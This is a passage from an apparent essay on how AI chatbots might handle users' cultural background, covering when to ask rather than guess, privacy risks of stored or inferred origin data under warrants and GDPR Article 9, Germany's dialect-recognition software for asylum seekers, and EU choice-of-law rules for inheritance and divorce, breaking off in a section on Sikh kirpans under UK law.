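Asking is the worst choice for the temperature, because the question is more trouble than the mistake it prevents and giving both scales takes almost no effort. Guessing is by far the worst choice for the marriage, where a wrong guess is more likely because even an AI that correctly guesses the user's origin doesn't know whether she likes the idea. Asking about the marriage is a bigger imposition than asking about the temperature, since the question is personal. A conditional answer takes longer to read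 and may leave out the case that applies to her.

The ranking at the bottom of the table is less secure than the one at the top. If the harm of a wrong answer about the marriage were 20 points instead of 200, the conditional answer would be best, with an expected loss of 5, followed by asking at 6 and guessing at 8. With the other numbers unchanged, asking is better than the conditional answer only when the harm exceeds 40 points. The burden of the question matters just as much. A user who fears that her reply could reach the authorities or her relatives might put that burden at 20 points, which would raise the expected loss from asking to 30 and make the conditional answer better.

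A chatbot can't measure any of these quantities precisely, but it can tell that a question about temperature is trivial and one about marriage isn't, which is enough to rule out the worst response in each case. It can also combine two responses by giving a short conditional answer and ending with a question. If the user doesn't want to reply, she already has something useful, and if she does, she can get advice that fits her better.

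### Better questions

People tire of questions. The participants in the workshop by Jeon and colleagues asked for more of them, but they had come to discuss the subject for two days, and a person with a practical problem may be less patient. Their own design used buttons to make answering easier. A stricter rule would be to ask only when the possible replies lead to different advice, since otherwise the question just collects information.

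Users also have to disclose personal information to answer questions. During the workshop, a participant looking for cooking ideas gave ChatGPT her home address after it suggested having ingredients delivered. The researchers warned participants about "privacy baiting", in which a chatbot draws out more than it needs, and recommend that a chatbot explain why it needs information before asking for it. It should also let users describe their circumstances in general terms. A user can write "My family doesn't talk about mental health" without naming a country or a religion, and that tells the chatbot enough to avoid bad advice. Jeon and colleagues suggest that good personalisation may depend less on who the user is than on the circumstances in which she needs help.

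Asking "Which culture are you?" also forces a false choice on the woman with several Asian backgrounds and the woman in Oslo. Allowing several answers helps only a little. If the woman in Oslo ticks both "Pakistani" and "Norwegian", the chatbot still doesn't know which community's norms she wants it to use for her brother. Such a form would have posed the same difficulty for the acculturated Mexican Americans who favoured telling the patient but were no keener than others on letting the patient decide.

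All three problems shrink if the question is about what the user wants in the matter at hand:

| The user's message | A question about identity | A question about the matter |
|---|---|---|
| What should I wear to a wedding? | What is your ethnic background? | Whose wedding is it, and have the couple asked for anything in particular? |
| Do I have to send my brother money? | Do you follow Pakistani or Norwegian customs? | Have you decided whether to help him, or would you like to think it through? |
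| My parents want me to marry a man they have chosen. What should I tell them? | Are arranged marriages part of your culture? | Would you like to get to know him, ask for more time or say no? |

The questions on the right are easier to answer and get more useful replies. They suit people who have never left their home town as well as migrants, so the chatbot can ask everyone, as the doctors do, without first guessing who is foreign. They also don't imply that a person's background explains her problem.

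One weakness of asking the user what she wants is that it assumes she knows. Jeon and colleagues noticed that participants often found out what they wanted only as the conversation went on, and that the chatbot's follow-up questions could steer them in directions they had not intended. The woman whose parents have chosen a husband for her may feel differently about the marriage when she thinks of the man than when she thinks of her mother. The chatbot should let her answer "I don't know" and be ready to ask again later without holding her to her first reply.

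She also needs to know that confidential help exists for people who are not free to refuse a marriage. The chatbot can tell her this in its first reply, without waiting for her to answer a question or disclose anything more. Saying no is an option only if her family will accept a refusal, and she may not feel able to type that they won't.

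## The privacy cost of a guessed or recorded origin

A user who tells a chatbot about her family or faith may get better advice, but she also creates a record that other people might read. Nourian and colleagues found that international students in the United States had reasons both to tell AI where they came from and to keep quiet about it.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the surveyed students rated AI's usefulness at an average of 4.27 for academic work but only 3.80 for social and cultural problems, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They also mentioned social, cultural and language problems more often than any other kind. In the 14 interviews that followed, one student wanted a tool that "should know where you're coming from", because life works differently in Nigeria and in Iran. Another kept using ChatGPT because it already had their history.

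A third interviewee, a woman from India, worried about where such information would go. "Will ICE get it?" she asked, meaning Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that deports people from the US. She also wondered whether her family in India could read her chats. She avoided long or personal conversations with AI, partly because the record might clash with what people at home expected of her. Yet she found AI easier to confide in than people, because it didn't know her family or friends.

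Both fears come from this one woman. Another student advised caution with immigration and medical questions but did not mention ICE, and Nourian and colleagues quote nobody else who feared relatives. They call privacy a major concern among participants but give no count, and they think it was one reason conversations stayed short. Students also complained that AI lost track of long conversations and made things up, which would also keep conversations short. Most of the interviewees were graduate students who spoke fluent English, so the study can't show how common these fears are among asylum seekers or people without papers.

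Still, she identified a risk that is greater for people who live between two countries. The host state can end her stay, and her community of origin can shame her or cut her off. A chat that is harmless if one of them sees it may do damage if the other does. If she asks how to tell her parents that she won't marry the man they have chosen, the chat could cause trouble with her family but wouldn't matter to an immigration officer. Asking whether her weekend job breaks the terms of her visa could put her stay at risk, even if her parents approve of the job. Someone who has never moved may also keep secrets from relatives, but the state can't deport him from his own country over those secrets.

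### What a chatbot may hold

If a user types "I am from India", the company keeps her statement in the chat log, where she can find it and usually delete it. The chatbot may also copy it into its memory, a set of notes it uses in later conversations. Some chatbots do this with names.

A chatbot may also infer her origin without telling her. The company could store the guess as a label on her account, or the guess could remain in the reasoning text that some models write before answering. It may also exist only as a pattern in the model's internal activity, like the guesses about gender and race that researchers have read from open models. In that case, there is no record of the guess to hand over once the model has answered. But anyone with the chat log can give it to a model and get much the same guess, so deleting the label does little for her privacy if the company keeps the chats.

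Pfefferkorn (2026) pointed out in a guest lecture at Harvard Law School that a chatbot that can remember more serves its user better, but also leaves the company with a fuller record of her life for the police to request.

### When a government asks for the chats

In October 2025, Forbes reported on what it called the first known US federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the case. An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. Investigators used these to get a warrant for data from the account behind them, including its owner's other conversations, name, address and payment data, and OpenAI complied by providing a spreadsheet.

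The agents worked for Homeland Security Investigations, a unit of ICE, as heise online's *Precedent* notes. The agency the student feared has therefore obtained ChatGPT user data at least once. But this warrant concerned a grave crime, not immigration, and sought only one account. Pfefferkorn thinks it was properly limited. She worries more about later warrants that might seek everyone who typed a certain prompt, as some warrants to Google have sought everyone who searched for a certain term. She also asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant based on prompts about someone's lack of legal immigration status.

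Governments now ask OpenAI for data much more often than they did two years ago. The table combines OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025 with newer figures from its *Trust & transparency* page. "Content" means what users typed or uploaded and what they got back, and "account details" means information such as names, email addresses and payments.

| Period | Requests for content | Requests for account details |
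|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 13 | 57 |
| July to December 2025 | 75 | 224 |
| January to June 2026 | 146 | 620 |

Requests for content rose elevenfold in eighteen months, from a very low start. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, or roughly one in ten million, given that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that autumn. The figures don't include the reasons for the requests, so it's unclear how many concerned immigration. They also leave out American national security requests, which OpenAI is allowed to report only as a range, in this case 0 to 249.

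Under OpenAI's (2026) policy, American authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to obtain the content of chats, but only a subpoena to obtain account details such as names. OpenAI says it will tell the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. It sometimes responds directly to requests from governments outside the US, if they are consistent with international human rights norms, and otherwise directs those governments to treaties and similar channels. For a refugee, a request from the government she fled could be the most dangerous kind.

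Account details alone can be enough to harm a migrant, because a name and an email address help an agency find someone. EFF, an American digital-rights group, keeps a list of subpoenas from the US Department of Homeland Security to technology companies. In one case on the list, from May 2025, Google gave ICE data about an international student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest. The authorities withdrew many of the other subpoenas after users or companies objected. The subpoenas typically sought basic subscriber data, so they are not evidence that immigration authorities are interested in chatbot conversations.

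A government may not need the company to get a user's chats, because it can search the user's device. *The Washington Post*'s *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* found a dozen court cases over two years in which public records cited chatbot transcripts. In many of them, the transcripts came from such a search. The US can't turn its own citizens away at the border for refusing a device search, but visa holders who refuse risk being denied entry, losing their visa or being deported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Learning How to Navigate Digital Device Searches at the US Border*. Relatives are also most likely to read the chats on the phone, since a mother in India, for example, may well know her daughter's passcode.

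### Is "user is probably Muslim" protected data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, limits what a company may record about a user's origin. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* bars companies from processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health or certain other traits unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent for specified purposes. Nationality and immigration status, the facts that matter most to an immigration agency, are not on the list, so they get this protection only if they also reveal a listed trait.

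In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that Article 9 covers data "revealing" a trait even when it does so indirectly, through "deduction or cross-referencing". Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests and published part of the declarations online. The Court found this contrary to EU law, according to its press release, *Arrêt de la Cour dans l'affaire C-184/20* (2022). The declarations named the person's spouse or partner, so readers could work out that someone lived with a person of the same sex, as Wyrick Robbins' *Special Category Edition* explains. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* reads the ruling as covering every trait listed in Article 9, including ethnic origin and religious belief.

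Suppose a woman in Oslo asks a chatbot where to buy halal meat, and it saves the note "user is probably Muslim". One can apply Article 9 to the note in four steps:

1. **Is the note personal data?** It is, because it describes her and the company keeps it with her account. It would be personal data even if she were a Christian cooking for Muslim guests.
2. **Does it reveal a listed trait?** It names a religious belief, so the only doubt comes from the word "probably". The UK regulator's guidance makes the answer depend on how certain the inference is, according to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*. The EU Court has set a lower bar. In Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, which covers this ruling and two later ones, the mere possibility of drawing the conclusion is enough.
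3. **Does the company process it?** Saving the note is processing, and so is consulting it before a later answer.
4. **Does an exception apply?** Explicit consent is the obvious candidate. But a question about butchers is not consent to a lasting note about her religion, and she can't explicitly consent to a note that nobody has shown her.

The company should therefore ask her before saving the note, or not save it. It could not defend itself by arguing that it only wanted to recommend shops. Brooks reports in *May you inadvertently be processing special category data?* that, in a later case about an online pharmacy, the Court held that data indirectly revealing someone's health counts as health data even if the business did not intend to process any. None of these cases involved a chatbot, though, and a court might treat a guess kept only for one answer more leniently than a saved note.

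A chatbot that saves only "asked about halal butchers" is a harder case. Anyone can deduce a probable religion from that note, so the ruling seems to cover it. This makes sense, because a company could otherwise store the note and work out the user's faith whenever it was useful. But the same reasoning would cover many first names, which also suggest ethnic origin. If every name were special category data, an ordinary customer list would need explicit consent. Regulators will have to draw the line somewhere short of that, and the ruling gives them little help in deciding where.

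The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* (Brandstätter, 2025) reported that the final proposal did not change the definition of special category data. The proposal would add an exception to Article 9 for AI. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* discusses this exception in connection with training, where sensitive data is hard to keep out of huge collections of text. That situation differs from deliberately recording one user's religion.

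The package has two main parts. Negotiators for Parliament, the member states and the Commission reached a provisional agreement on the AI part on 7 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The other part, which would amend the GDPR, had not reached that stage by June. Two parliamentary committees share responsibility for it, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, and member states have resisted some of it. A compromise draft from February 2026 removed the Commission's new definition of personal data, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. As of June 2026, the existing Article 9 therefore still applied to the halal note.

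Article 9 protects users from the state mainly by limiting the data that companies store. It does not stop a European court from ordering a company to hand over data it has lawfully stored, and it would not have helped the student from India, because she lives in the US.

### How Germany guesses where asylum seekers come from

Some authorities infer people's origins themselves. Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used dialect-recognition software since 2017 to help check where asylum seekers come from. The Sussex Centre for Migration Research attributes the software's introduction to the large number of arrivals in 2015 and 2016 and to a scandal over Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had obtained protection by pretending to be Syrian.

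Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) explains how the software, called DIAS, works. BAMF uses it for applicants over 14 whose identity papers are missing or suspect. An official dials an in-house number, and the applicant spends two or three minutes describing a picture over the phone in their mother tongue. The software compares the recording with statistical models of Dari, Persian and five Arabic dialects. It returns probabilities, such as 85 per cent Gulf Arabic, 10 per cent Levantine and 5 per cent Maghrebi. If the result contradicts the applicant's account, the interviewer can ask more pointed questions at the hearing.

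BAMF puts the software's recognition rate at up to 85 per cent, so even at its best it gets about 15 people in every 100 wrong. This matters more than it may seem to, because most applicants are probably telling the truth. Suppose, with an invented share, that 900 of 1,000 applicants state their origin correctly and 100 do not. If the software is wrong about 15 per cent of each group, and every wrong result for a truthful applicant contradicts their account, then:

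*truthful applicants contradicted = 900 × 0.15 = 135*

*untruthful applicants contradicted = 100 × 0.85 = 85*

Of the 220 people whose accounts the software contradicts, 135 (61 per cent) have told the truth. An interviewer who treats a contradiction as strong evidence of lying would be wrong about most of these people.

The software can also help applicants. Someone who has lost her passport may have only her word to prove where she is from, and a matching result supports it. BAMF stresses that the result is only one piece of evidence and that people make the decisions. But according to Verfassungsblog, BAMF can't state precisely how much weight officials give the result, and it doesn't train them properly in how the software works or where it fails. A university in Nuremberg evaluated DIAS in 2024, but the findings had not been published by June 2026.

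Linguists have doubted the method. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* reports that a computational linguist at the centre that supplies BAMF's training data called it "pretty much hopeless". Language borders often don't follow state borders, and a Bundestag paper says that people who grew up with several dialects, for example because they spent years fleeing, are particularly hard to place. A result split evenly between Levantine and Iraqi Arabic might come from a Syrian who lived in Baghdad for ten years, or from a bad phone line. A chatbot's guess split between two countries is ambiguous in the same way.

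DIAS analyses only a few minutes of an applicant's speech, whereas a chat log may contain years of someone's writing. *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) reports that BAMF also extracts data from applicants' phones on a large scale, and that its digital tools are expensive, error-prone and seldom helpful. There is no sign that BAMF analyses chatbot conversations to find out where people come from. Asylum applicants know they are giving a speech sample and can dispute the result at the hearing, but a user can't dispute a hidden note that a chatbot has made about her origin, because she doesn't know it exists.

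### What each safeguard costs

Companies can reduce these risks in several ways, but each makes the chatbot less useful or leaves part of the record exposed.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What remains exposed | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No storage | Later requests for old chats | The chat while it is open | The user has to explain herself every time and can't reread the advice |
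| Use within one conversation only | Old facts and guesses affecting new answers | The saved chat, unless she deletes it | She has to explain herself every time |
| Visible and editable memory | Hidden or mistaken notes | The notes, to anyone with her phone or a warrant | She has to check the notes |
| Conditional answer | Having to disclose her background to get advice | Whatever her question gives away | The reply is longer and may leave out her case |

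A company can't hand over data it has not kept. Pfefferkorn recalls that Google stopped storing Android users' location history after police began demanding it in bulk. Chatbot companies offer consumers weaker protection. OpenAI offers complete non-retention only to some business customers. It deletes temporary chats within 30 days, except for banned accounts or when the law requires it to keep them. In a lawsuit brought by *The New York Times*, for example, a court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats indefinitely, an obligation that lasted until 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

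An assistant that stores nothing between chats also couldn't do what some students valued most, which was to track their progress and remind them of tax and immigration deadlines. Forgetting probably matters less for advice about customs, since several of the young adults in the design workshop noticed little difference when they used ChatGPT's temporary mode.

A fact can be limited to one conversation and still be stored. If a user writes that she is from India, the chatbot may never mention it in later conversations, but the original chat can stay on the company's servers for years. The limit protects her from stale assumptions, but it doesn't stop authorities from obtaining the chat with a warrant.

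Letting users see a chatbot's notes about them is the best remedy for a mistaken guess. The woman in Oslo could find "user is probably Muslim", see that the chatbot had misread her shopping, and delete it. The company could also ask for her explicit consent when it shows her the notes. But a relative or a border officer holding her phone could then read one page instead of hundreds of chats. The company could require a separate password to view the notes, though in some families refusing to unlock them would reveal as much as the notes themselves.

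A conditional answer makes much of this unnecessary. If the woman in Oslo asks what to cook for her new neighbours, the chatbot can suggest a dish and add what to change if the guests eat only halal food, without learning or recording anyone's religion. This works less well when the question discloses the trait. Someone who asks how to take her tablets while she fasts for Ramadan has already revealed her probable faith, and wording the reply carefully won't remove that from the log.

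One of the students suggested a warning that would appear while a user was typing something sensitive. The user could still choose what to send, but a warning on every question about visas might frighten off the people who most need an answer. Another student wanted the university to run the AI on its own machines, and would then have given it "a bunch of context over time". That would keep the chats away from OpenAI, but some students also feared that professors or college staff would see their data, and a university, like OpenAI, has to obey a valid warrant.

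If a chatbot keeps notes, it can record the user's preferences instead of her identity. "Prefers recipes without pork" reveals less than "Muslim", because it also fits Jews, vegetarians and people who dislike pork. After C-184/20 it may still count as special category data, so the company would be wise to ask her before saving it. The narrower note is also less useful, since it won't help the chatbot suggest a good time for a dinner during Ramadan. But it can't mislead the chatbot about her views on marriage, and she would find it much easier to explain to a relative.

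## Which family law follows a person across a border

Courts also have to choose which country's law to apply to people with ties to several countries. When someone dies or divorces, a judge can't leave the choice open, because there is one estate to divide or one marriage to end. Every country therefore has rules for making this choice, which sometimes require a German judge to apply French or Moroccan law. The rules rely on a fact that ties the person to a country, such as their nationality or where they live. As more people moved, European lawmakers changed which fact they used.

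### Nationality and domicile

Germany, Italy and Spain long used nationality to decide which country's law governed an inheritance. Nationality is easy to check, and the rule lets emigrants keep the family law they grew up with. But if a Moroccan man moved to Germany at 20 and died there at 80 without becoming a German citizen, Moroccan law would still divide his estate. The rule also gives no single answer for someone with two nationalities, or for a married couple who don't share one.

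English law has traditionally used domicile, which roughly means a person's permanent home. Everyone gets a domicile at birth, usually their father's, and keeps it until they settle elsewhere intending to stay for good. In *Ramsay v Liverpool Royal Infirmary* (1930), the House of Lords considered the will of George Bowie, a Glasgow man who had lived in Liverpool for about the last 35 years of his life. The will met Scottish requirements but not English ones. Bowie had shown no wish to go back to Scotland, even for a visit, but the judges found too little evidence that he had meant to give up his Scottish domicile, so the will was valid.

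When someone's domicile is disputed after they have died, a court has to work out where they intended to live permanently. This is especially hard with migrants, because many say for decades that they will go home one day, and some partly intend to.

### Inheritance under EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 650/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called the Succession Regulation, uses a different test. It covers deaths on or after 17 August 2015 and binds every member state except Denmark and Ireland. It determines only which country's rules apply, and each country still decides how much a widow or a son inherits.

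Under Article 21, the default is the law of the country where the person had their habitual residence, meaning the place where their life was centred, when they died. There is no minimum stay. The authority handling the estate looks at the person's last years as a whole, including how long and how regularly they were in a country, and why.

CNUE's *ENN Handbook Successions* (2025), a guide from the European notaries' association, gives two examples of how to determine habitual residence. In the first, a German spends the week in Luxembourg, where he works and owns a flat, and every weekend in his home town in Germany, where most of his family live. His habitual residence is in Germany, although he spends more time in Luxembourg. In the second, a Frenchman on a two-year posting to the United Arab Emirates has taken his wife and children but kept the house in France. The handbook calls this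 case unclear but leans towards France.

The EU's Court of Justice held, in a case that the blog Conflict of Laws analyses, that a person can have only one habitual residence at death. This applies even to a retired American who divides his time equally between France and the United States, though his nationality may then be the deciding factor. There is a narrow exception for someone who was "manifestly more closely connected" with another country. The notaries suggest it might cover a Frenchman who dies in Shanghai after almost ten years there, a few months before his planned return.

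The default has a drawback for people who move, because the law governing their estate changes with their habitual residence, and nobody has to tell them. In another of CNUE's examples, an Austrian makes no will because he is happy for Austrian law to give his wife a third of his estate and his son the rest. Shortly before his death he settles in Finland, so Finnish law divides the estate instead.

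He could have prevented this under Article 22, which lets a person choose the law of any country whose nationality they hold at the time of the choice or at death. They must make the choice in a will or similar document, expressly or by clear implication. The choice covers the whole estate, so the Austrian could not have chosen Finnish law for a cabin in Finland and Austrian law for a flat in Austria. Nor could he have chosen Finnish law just because he lived in Finland.

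The Regulation's preamble says the choice is limited to nationality to ensure a real connection with the chosen law and to stop people from choosing a law to avoid a reserved share. A reserved share is the part of an estate that some countries guarantee to close relatives whatever the will says. Without the limit, a father could choose the law of a country that would let him disinherit his children.

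Under Article 35, a court may refuse to apply a foreign rule if the result would be "manifestly incompatible" with the public policy of the court's own country. CNUE's example is a law that treats daughters differently from sons. The difference must affect the outcome of the case, and a notary who rejects the rule should still apply the rest of the foreign law where possible.

### One will under three laws

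Suppose Yassine, a widower with French and Moroccan nationality, lives in Cologne. He has a son and a daughter, but his will leaves his entire estate of 360,000 euros to the friend who nursed him. German law applies because he lives in Germany, unless he chooses French or Moroccan law. The table ignores taxes and costs, and its Moroccan row uses the traditional rules for Muslims.

| Applicable law | Friend | Son | Daughter |
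|---|---|---|---|
| German (no choice) | €180,000 | €90,000 | €90,000 |
| French (chosen) | €120,000 | €120,000 | €120,000 |
| Moroccan (chosen), before any public policy objection | €120,000 | €160,000 | €80,000 |

Without a will, each child would inherit half the estate under German law. The compulsory share is half of that, as IamExpat's *A guide to inheritance and probate in Germany* explains, so each child can claim a quarter. This claim is for money, and the friend remains the only heir, according to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Compulsory Portion*. French law reserves two-thirds of the estate for two children, so Yassine can give away only the remaining third. The traditional Moroccan rules also let him leave a third to someone who is not an heir, but a son gets twice as much of the rest as a daughter.

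Choosing Moroccan law also makes Yassine's religion relevant, because Morocco has separate family rules for its Jewish citizens. Under Article 37, the court would use Morocco's own rules to decide which set applies to him.

A German court would probably object to the daughter's 80,000 euros. If it rejected only the unequal split, the children might share their 240,000 euros equally, as they would under French law. But suppose Yassine had left nothing to the friend and simply chosen Moroccan law. His son would get 240,000 euros and his daughter 120,000, which is more than the 90,000 that German law guarantees her. One could argue that the court should accept this, since he could have left her even less under German law. That argument is fairly strong if he knew the rule and wanted this result, but much weaker if he chose Moroccan law out of attachment to the country without realising how it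 would affect his daughter.

Courts can also reject a Western country's law on public policy grounds. English law guarantees children no fixed share of a parent's estate. *Forced Heirship under German Law* reports that in June 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to apply this rule to the estate of a British man who had lived in Germany and chosen English law, because it found that the rule violated German public policy.

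If Yassine doesn't choose a law and settles in Spain, Spanish law will replace German law. A choice of French law would still be valid after the move. Even if German law suits him best, he can't make sure that it applies unless he becomes German. The Regulation doesn't bind Moroccan courts, so they might apply different rules to a house he owns in Rabat.

### Divorce under EU law

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1259/2010* (2010), known as Rome III, follows a similar pattern for divorce. The member states could not agree on common rules, so it applies only in those that opted in, and 16 had done so by 2017.

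Under Article 5, spouses can agree to use the law of the country where they live, the country where they last both lived if one of them still lives there, either spouse's country of nationality, or the country whose court hears the case. Unlike Yassine with his estate, they can therefore choose the law of the country where they live. They must both sign and date a written agreement. The preamble calls the informed choice of both spouses "a basic principle".

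If they have made no valid choice, Article 8 provides a list, and the court uses the first item that fits:

1. The law of the country where both spouses habitually live.
2. The law of the country where they last lived together, if they stopped living there no more than a year ago and one of them still does.
3. The law of the nationality they share.
4. The law of the court hearing the case.

The regulation limits the use of foreign law in two ways. Under Article 10, the court uses its own law if the foreign law does not allow divorce or denies one spouse equal access to it because of their sex. Article 12 is a general public policy exception like the one for inheritance.

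### The divorce of Soha Sahyouni and Raja Mamisch

The judgment in *Soha Sahyouni v Raja Mamisch* (2017), case C-372/16, describes a couple who married in Homs, Syria, in 1999. Both were Syrian by birth, but he became German in 1977 and she became German after the wedding. They lived in Germany until 2003 and then in Homs. They left in 2011 because of the civil war, and after a short time in Germany they lived alternately in Kuwait and Lebanon.

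In May 2013, Mamisch's representative pronounced the divorce formula before a religious court in Latakia, Syria, and the court declared the couple divorced. In September, Sahyouni signed a statement that she had received the 20,000 dollars due to her under religious law. Mamisch then asked the German authorities to recognise the divorce.

The president of the Higher Regional Court in Munich agreed, reasoning that the couple had no shared home and that Syrian nationality was the one that mattered in their lives. Sahyouni challenged this decision, and the Munich court asked the Court of Justice whether Rome III covered such a divorce. In December 2017, the Court of Justice ruled that it did not. Rome III covers only divorces granted by a court or public authority, or under its supervision. In this case, the husband's declaration had ended the marriage, and the religious court had only confirmed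 it.

That left a gap in German law, which had relied on Rome III for these cases. The German parliament filled it in 2018 by applying most of the regulation's rules to private divorces under national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2020), then applied the list in order. The couple had no shared habitual residence in May 2013, and the second item didn't fit either. The third item pointed to both German and Syrian law, because the couple shared both nationalities. In such cases German law gives German nationality priority, regardless of which nationality matters more in the person's life, and the BGH noted similar rules in Italy, Greece, Austria, Poland, Slovenia and Slovakia. German law therefore applied. It allows only a court to end a marriage, so the BGH refused to recognise the divorce, although it was valid in Syria.

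The Munich president and the BGH chose different laws for the same couple on the same facts. The president asked which nationality the couple lived by, while the BGH applied a fixed priority between their two nationalities. The fixed rule is more predictable, but it disregards one of the nationalities.

The case also raised the question of whether a court should reject a discriminatory law outright or only when it harms the person in the case. Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, the Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice, read Article 10 as requiring outright rejection. According to the press release *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-372/16* (2017), he thought that a law giving a wife less access to divorce than her husband should not be applied even with her consent. The Court of Justice did not need to decide the point.

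The BGH took the second view of German public policy. It reasoned that if a woman wants the divorce and accepts how it happened, refusing to recognise it would deny her the right to decide about her own marriage. But Sahyouni had not taken part in the hearing, and she objected as soon as she learned of the German proceedings. Her husband's representative had also written the statement she signed. The BGH held that accepting money after a divorce was not the same as agreeing to it, so public policy would have blocked recognition even if Syrian law had applied.

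### Shachar's proposal to divide authority

European law mostly applies one country's law to a whole estate or divorce. The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar's *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) proposes dividing authority within one country between the state and a religious or cultural community. Her earlier article, *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies* (2000), describes what she calls the paradox of multicultural vulnerability. A state that lets a minority control its own family law may make relations between groups fairer while exposing some members, often women, to worse treatment within their group. Shachar doesn't want those members to have to choose between their culture and their rights.

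*Transforming Transformative Accommodation*, a study of maintenance claims by Palestinian Muslim women in Israel, describes Shachar's model. The model divides legal disputes into smaller matters and gives neither religious nor civil authorities a monopoly. For example, a religious court might decide whether a couple is divorced, while a civil court divides their property. People also have defined ways to switch from one authority to the other if the first fails them. Shachar expects the two to compete for the loyalty of people who belong to both, which should push each to treat them better. For instance, a religious court would have a reason to change if women kept taking their claims to the civil court.

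The main objection is that the people who most need to switch may be the least able to. A wife who goes to the civil court may lose her parents' support or her place in the community, and her husband's relatives may tell her that a decent woman wouldn't do it. If few women dare to leave, the religious court faces little competition. The *Michigan Law Review*'s *Individual Vulnerability and Cultural Transformation*, a largely admiring review of the book, concludes that Shachar overestimates how well her design would work.

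One can reply that women face this pressure under any system, and that a second court at least gives them somewhere to go. Even a woman who never uses the second court may bargain better because she has that option. But this helps only if her family believes she might go and she has the money and information to do so. The same problem affects the choice of law in a European divorce, because a signed agreement doesn't show whether a spouse was pressured into signing it.

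### What an AI adviser could borrow

The EU rules start with the law of the place where a person's life is centred, let the person expressly choose another law instead, and rule out a few results whichever law applies. An AI adviser could likewise start from the norms of the place where the user lives, switch when the user asks for others, and refuse to help with a few results whatever norms the user invokes.

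For legal questions, defaulting to the law of the country where a user lives is better than guessing from a name. Yassine's home in Cologne determines which law applies if he makes no choice, even though his surname may suggest Morocco. A chatbot can't investigate his life as a court would, and it shouldn't build a file on him to try. It can usually ask which country he lives in and leave the rare unclear cases to a notary.

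A user's express choice of which country's law or customs to discuss needs fewer restrictions than a choice of law in a will. EU law limits the choice in a will partly to protect heirs, but explaining Moroccan customs to someone without a Moroccan passport doesn't reduce any heir's reserved share. Restrictions matter more when the advice affects someone outside the conversation. If a father asks how to leave his daughter as little as possible, the chatbot should tell him what the law guarantees her.

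The BGH's approach to the outer limit also suits an adviser better than the Advocate General's. If a chatbot refused to discuss divorce by a husband's declaration because the rule favours men, it would fail a woman who wants such a divorce and needs to know whether Germany will recognise it. A chatbot can explain the procedure to her and warn her that Germany may not recognise the divorce, and still refuse to help a husband trick his wife into signing a consent.

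The analogy fails in one respect, because a court must pick one law, while an adviser can explain several. An adviser could tell Yassine, "If you live in Germany and choose no law, German law will normally apply. You can choose the law of a country whose nationality you hold, but a German court may reject a rule that gives your daughter less than your son." The adviser can also combine norms in ways the Succession Regulation forbids, using German law to set the children's shares and Moroccan custom to decide how to tell the family about the will.

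But the adviser can't choose which law the court will apply. Yassine has to make that choice in his will, and telling a chatbot that he considers himself Moroccan isn't enough. The general rule also has exceptions that a chatbot could easily miss. CNUE warns that a Ukrainian living in Poland can't rely on a choice of Ukrainian law there, because an older treaty between the two countries takes priority and doesn't provide for such a choice. If she moves to the Netherlands and dies there, the same clause is valid.

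## A Sikh traveller's kirpan: when local law forbids what a community requires

People can choose, within limits, which country's law divides their estate, but they are subject to the criminal law of the country they are in. A Sikh who has worn a kirpan, a small dagger, every day for years can therefore commit an offence just by arriving in a country that bans carrying it.

A kirpan is a dagger worn by Sikhs. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Multani v. Commission scolaire Marguerite-Bourgeoys* describes it as a symbolic weapon and one of five things that practising Sikhs must wear at all times, along with uncut hair, a wooden comb, a steel bracelet and a special undergarment. The duty applies to initiated Sikhs, and many Sikhs are never initiated. *A murder in the UK reopens debate* (Singh, 2026) explains that the kirpan is linked to a duty to protect other people, but it gives the wearer no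 legal right to use force. A Sikh chaplain told a Canadian court that the word comes from "kirpa", meaning mercy and kindness, and "aan", meaning honour. He said that believers wear it even in bed and must not use it to hurt anyone. Because the kirpan has a metal blade, a police officer who knows nothing about Sikhs will see it as a knife.

### The British exemption

Under section 139 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1988*, anyone in England, Wales or Northern Ireland who has a blade in a public place commits an offence, with a maximum sentence of four years. The only general exception is a folding pocketknife with a cutting edge of up to three inches. But an accused person has a defence if they can prove they had the blade for use at work, for religious reasons or as part of a national costume. The section doesn't mention Sikhs or kirpans, and it sets no maximum length for a religious blade.

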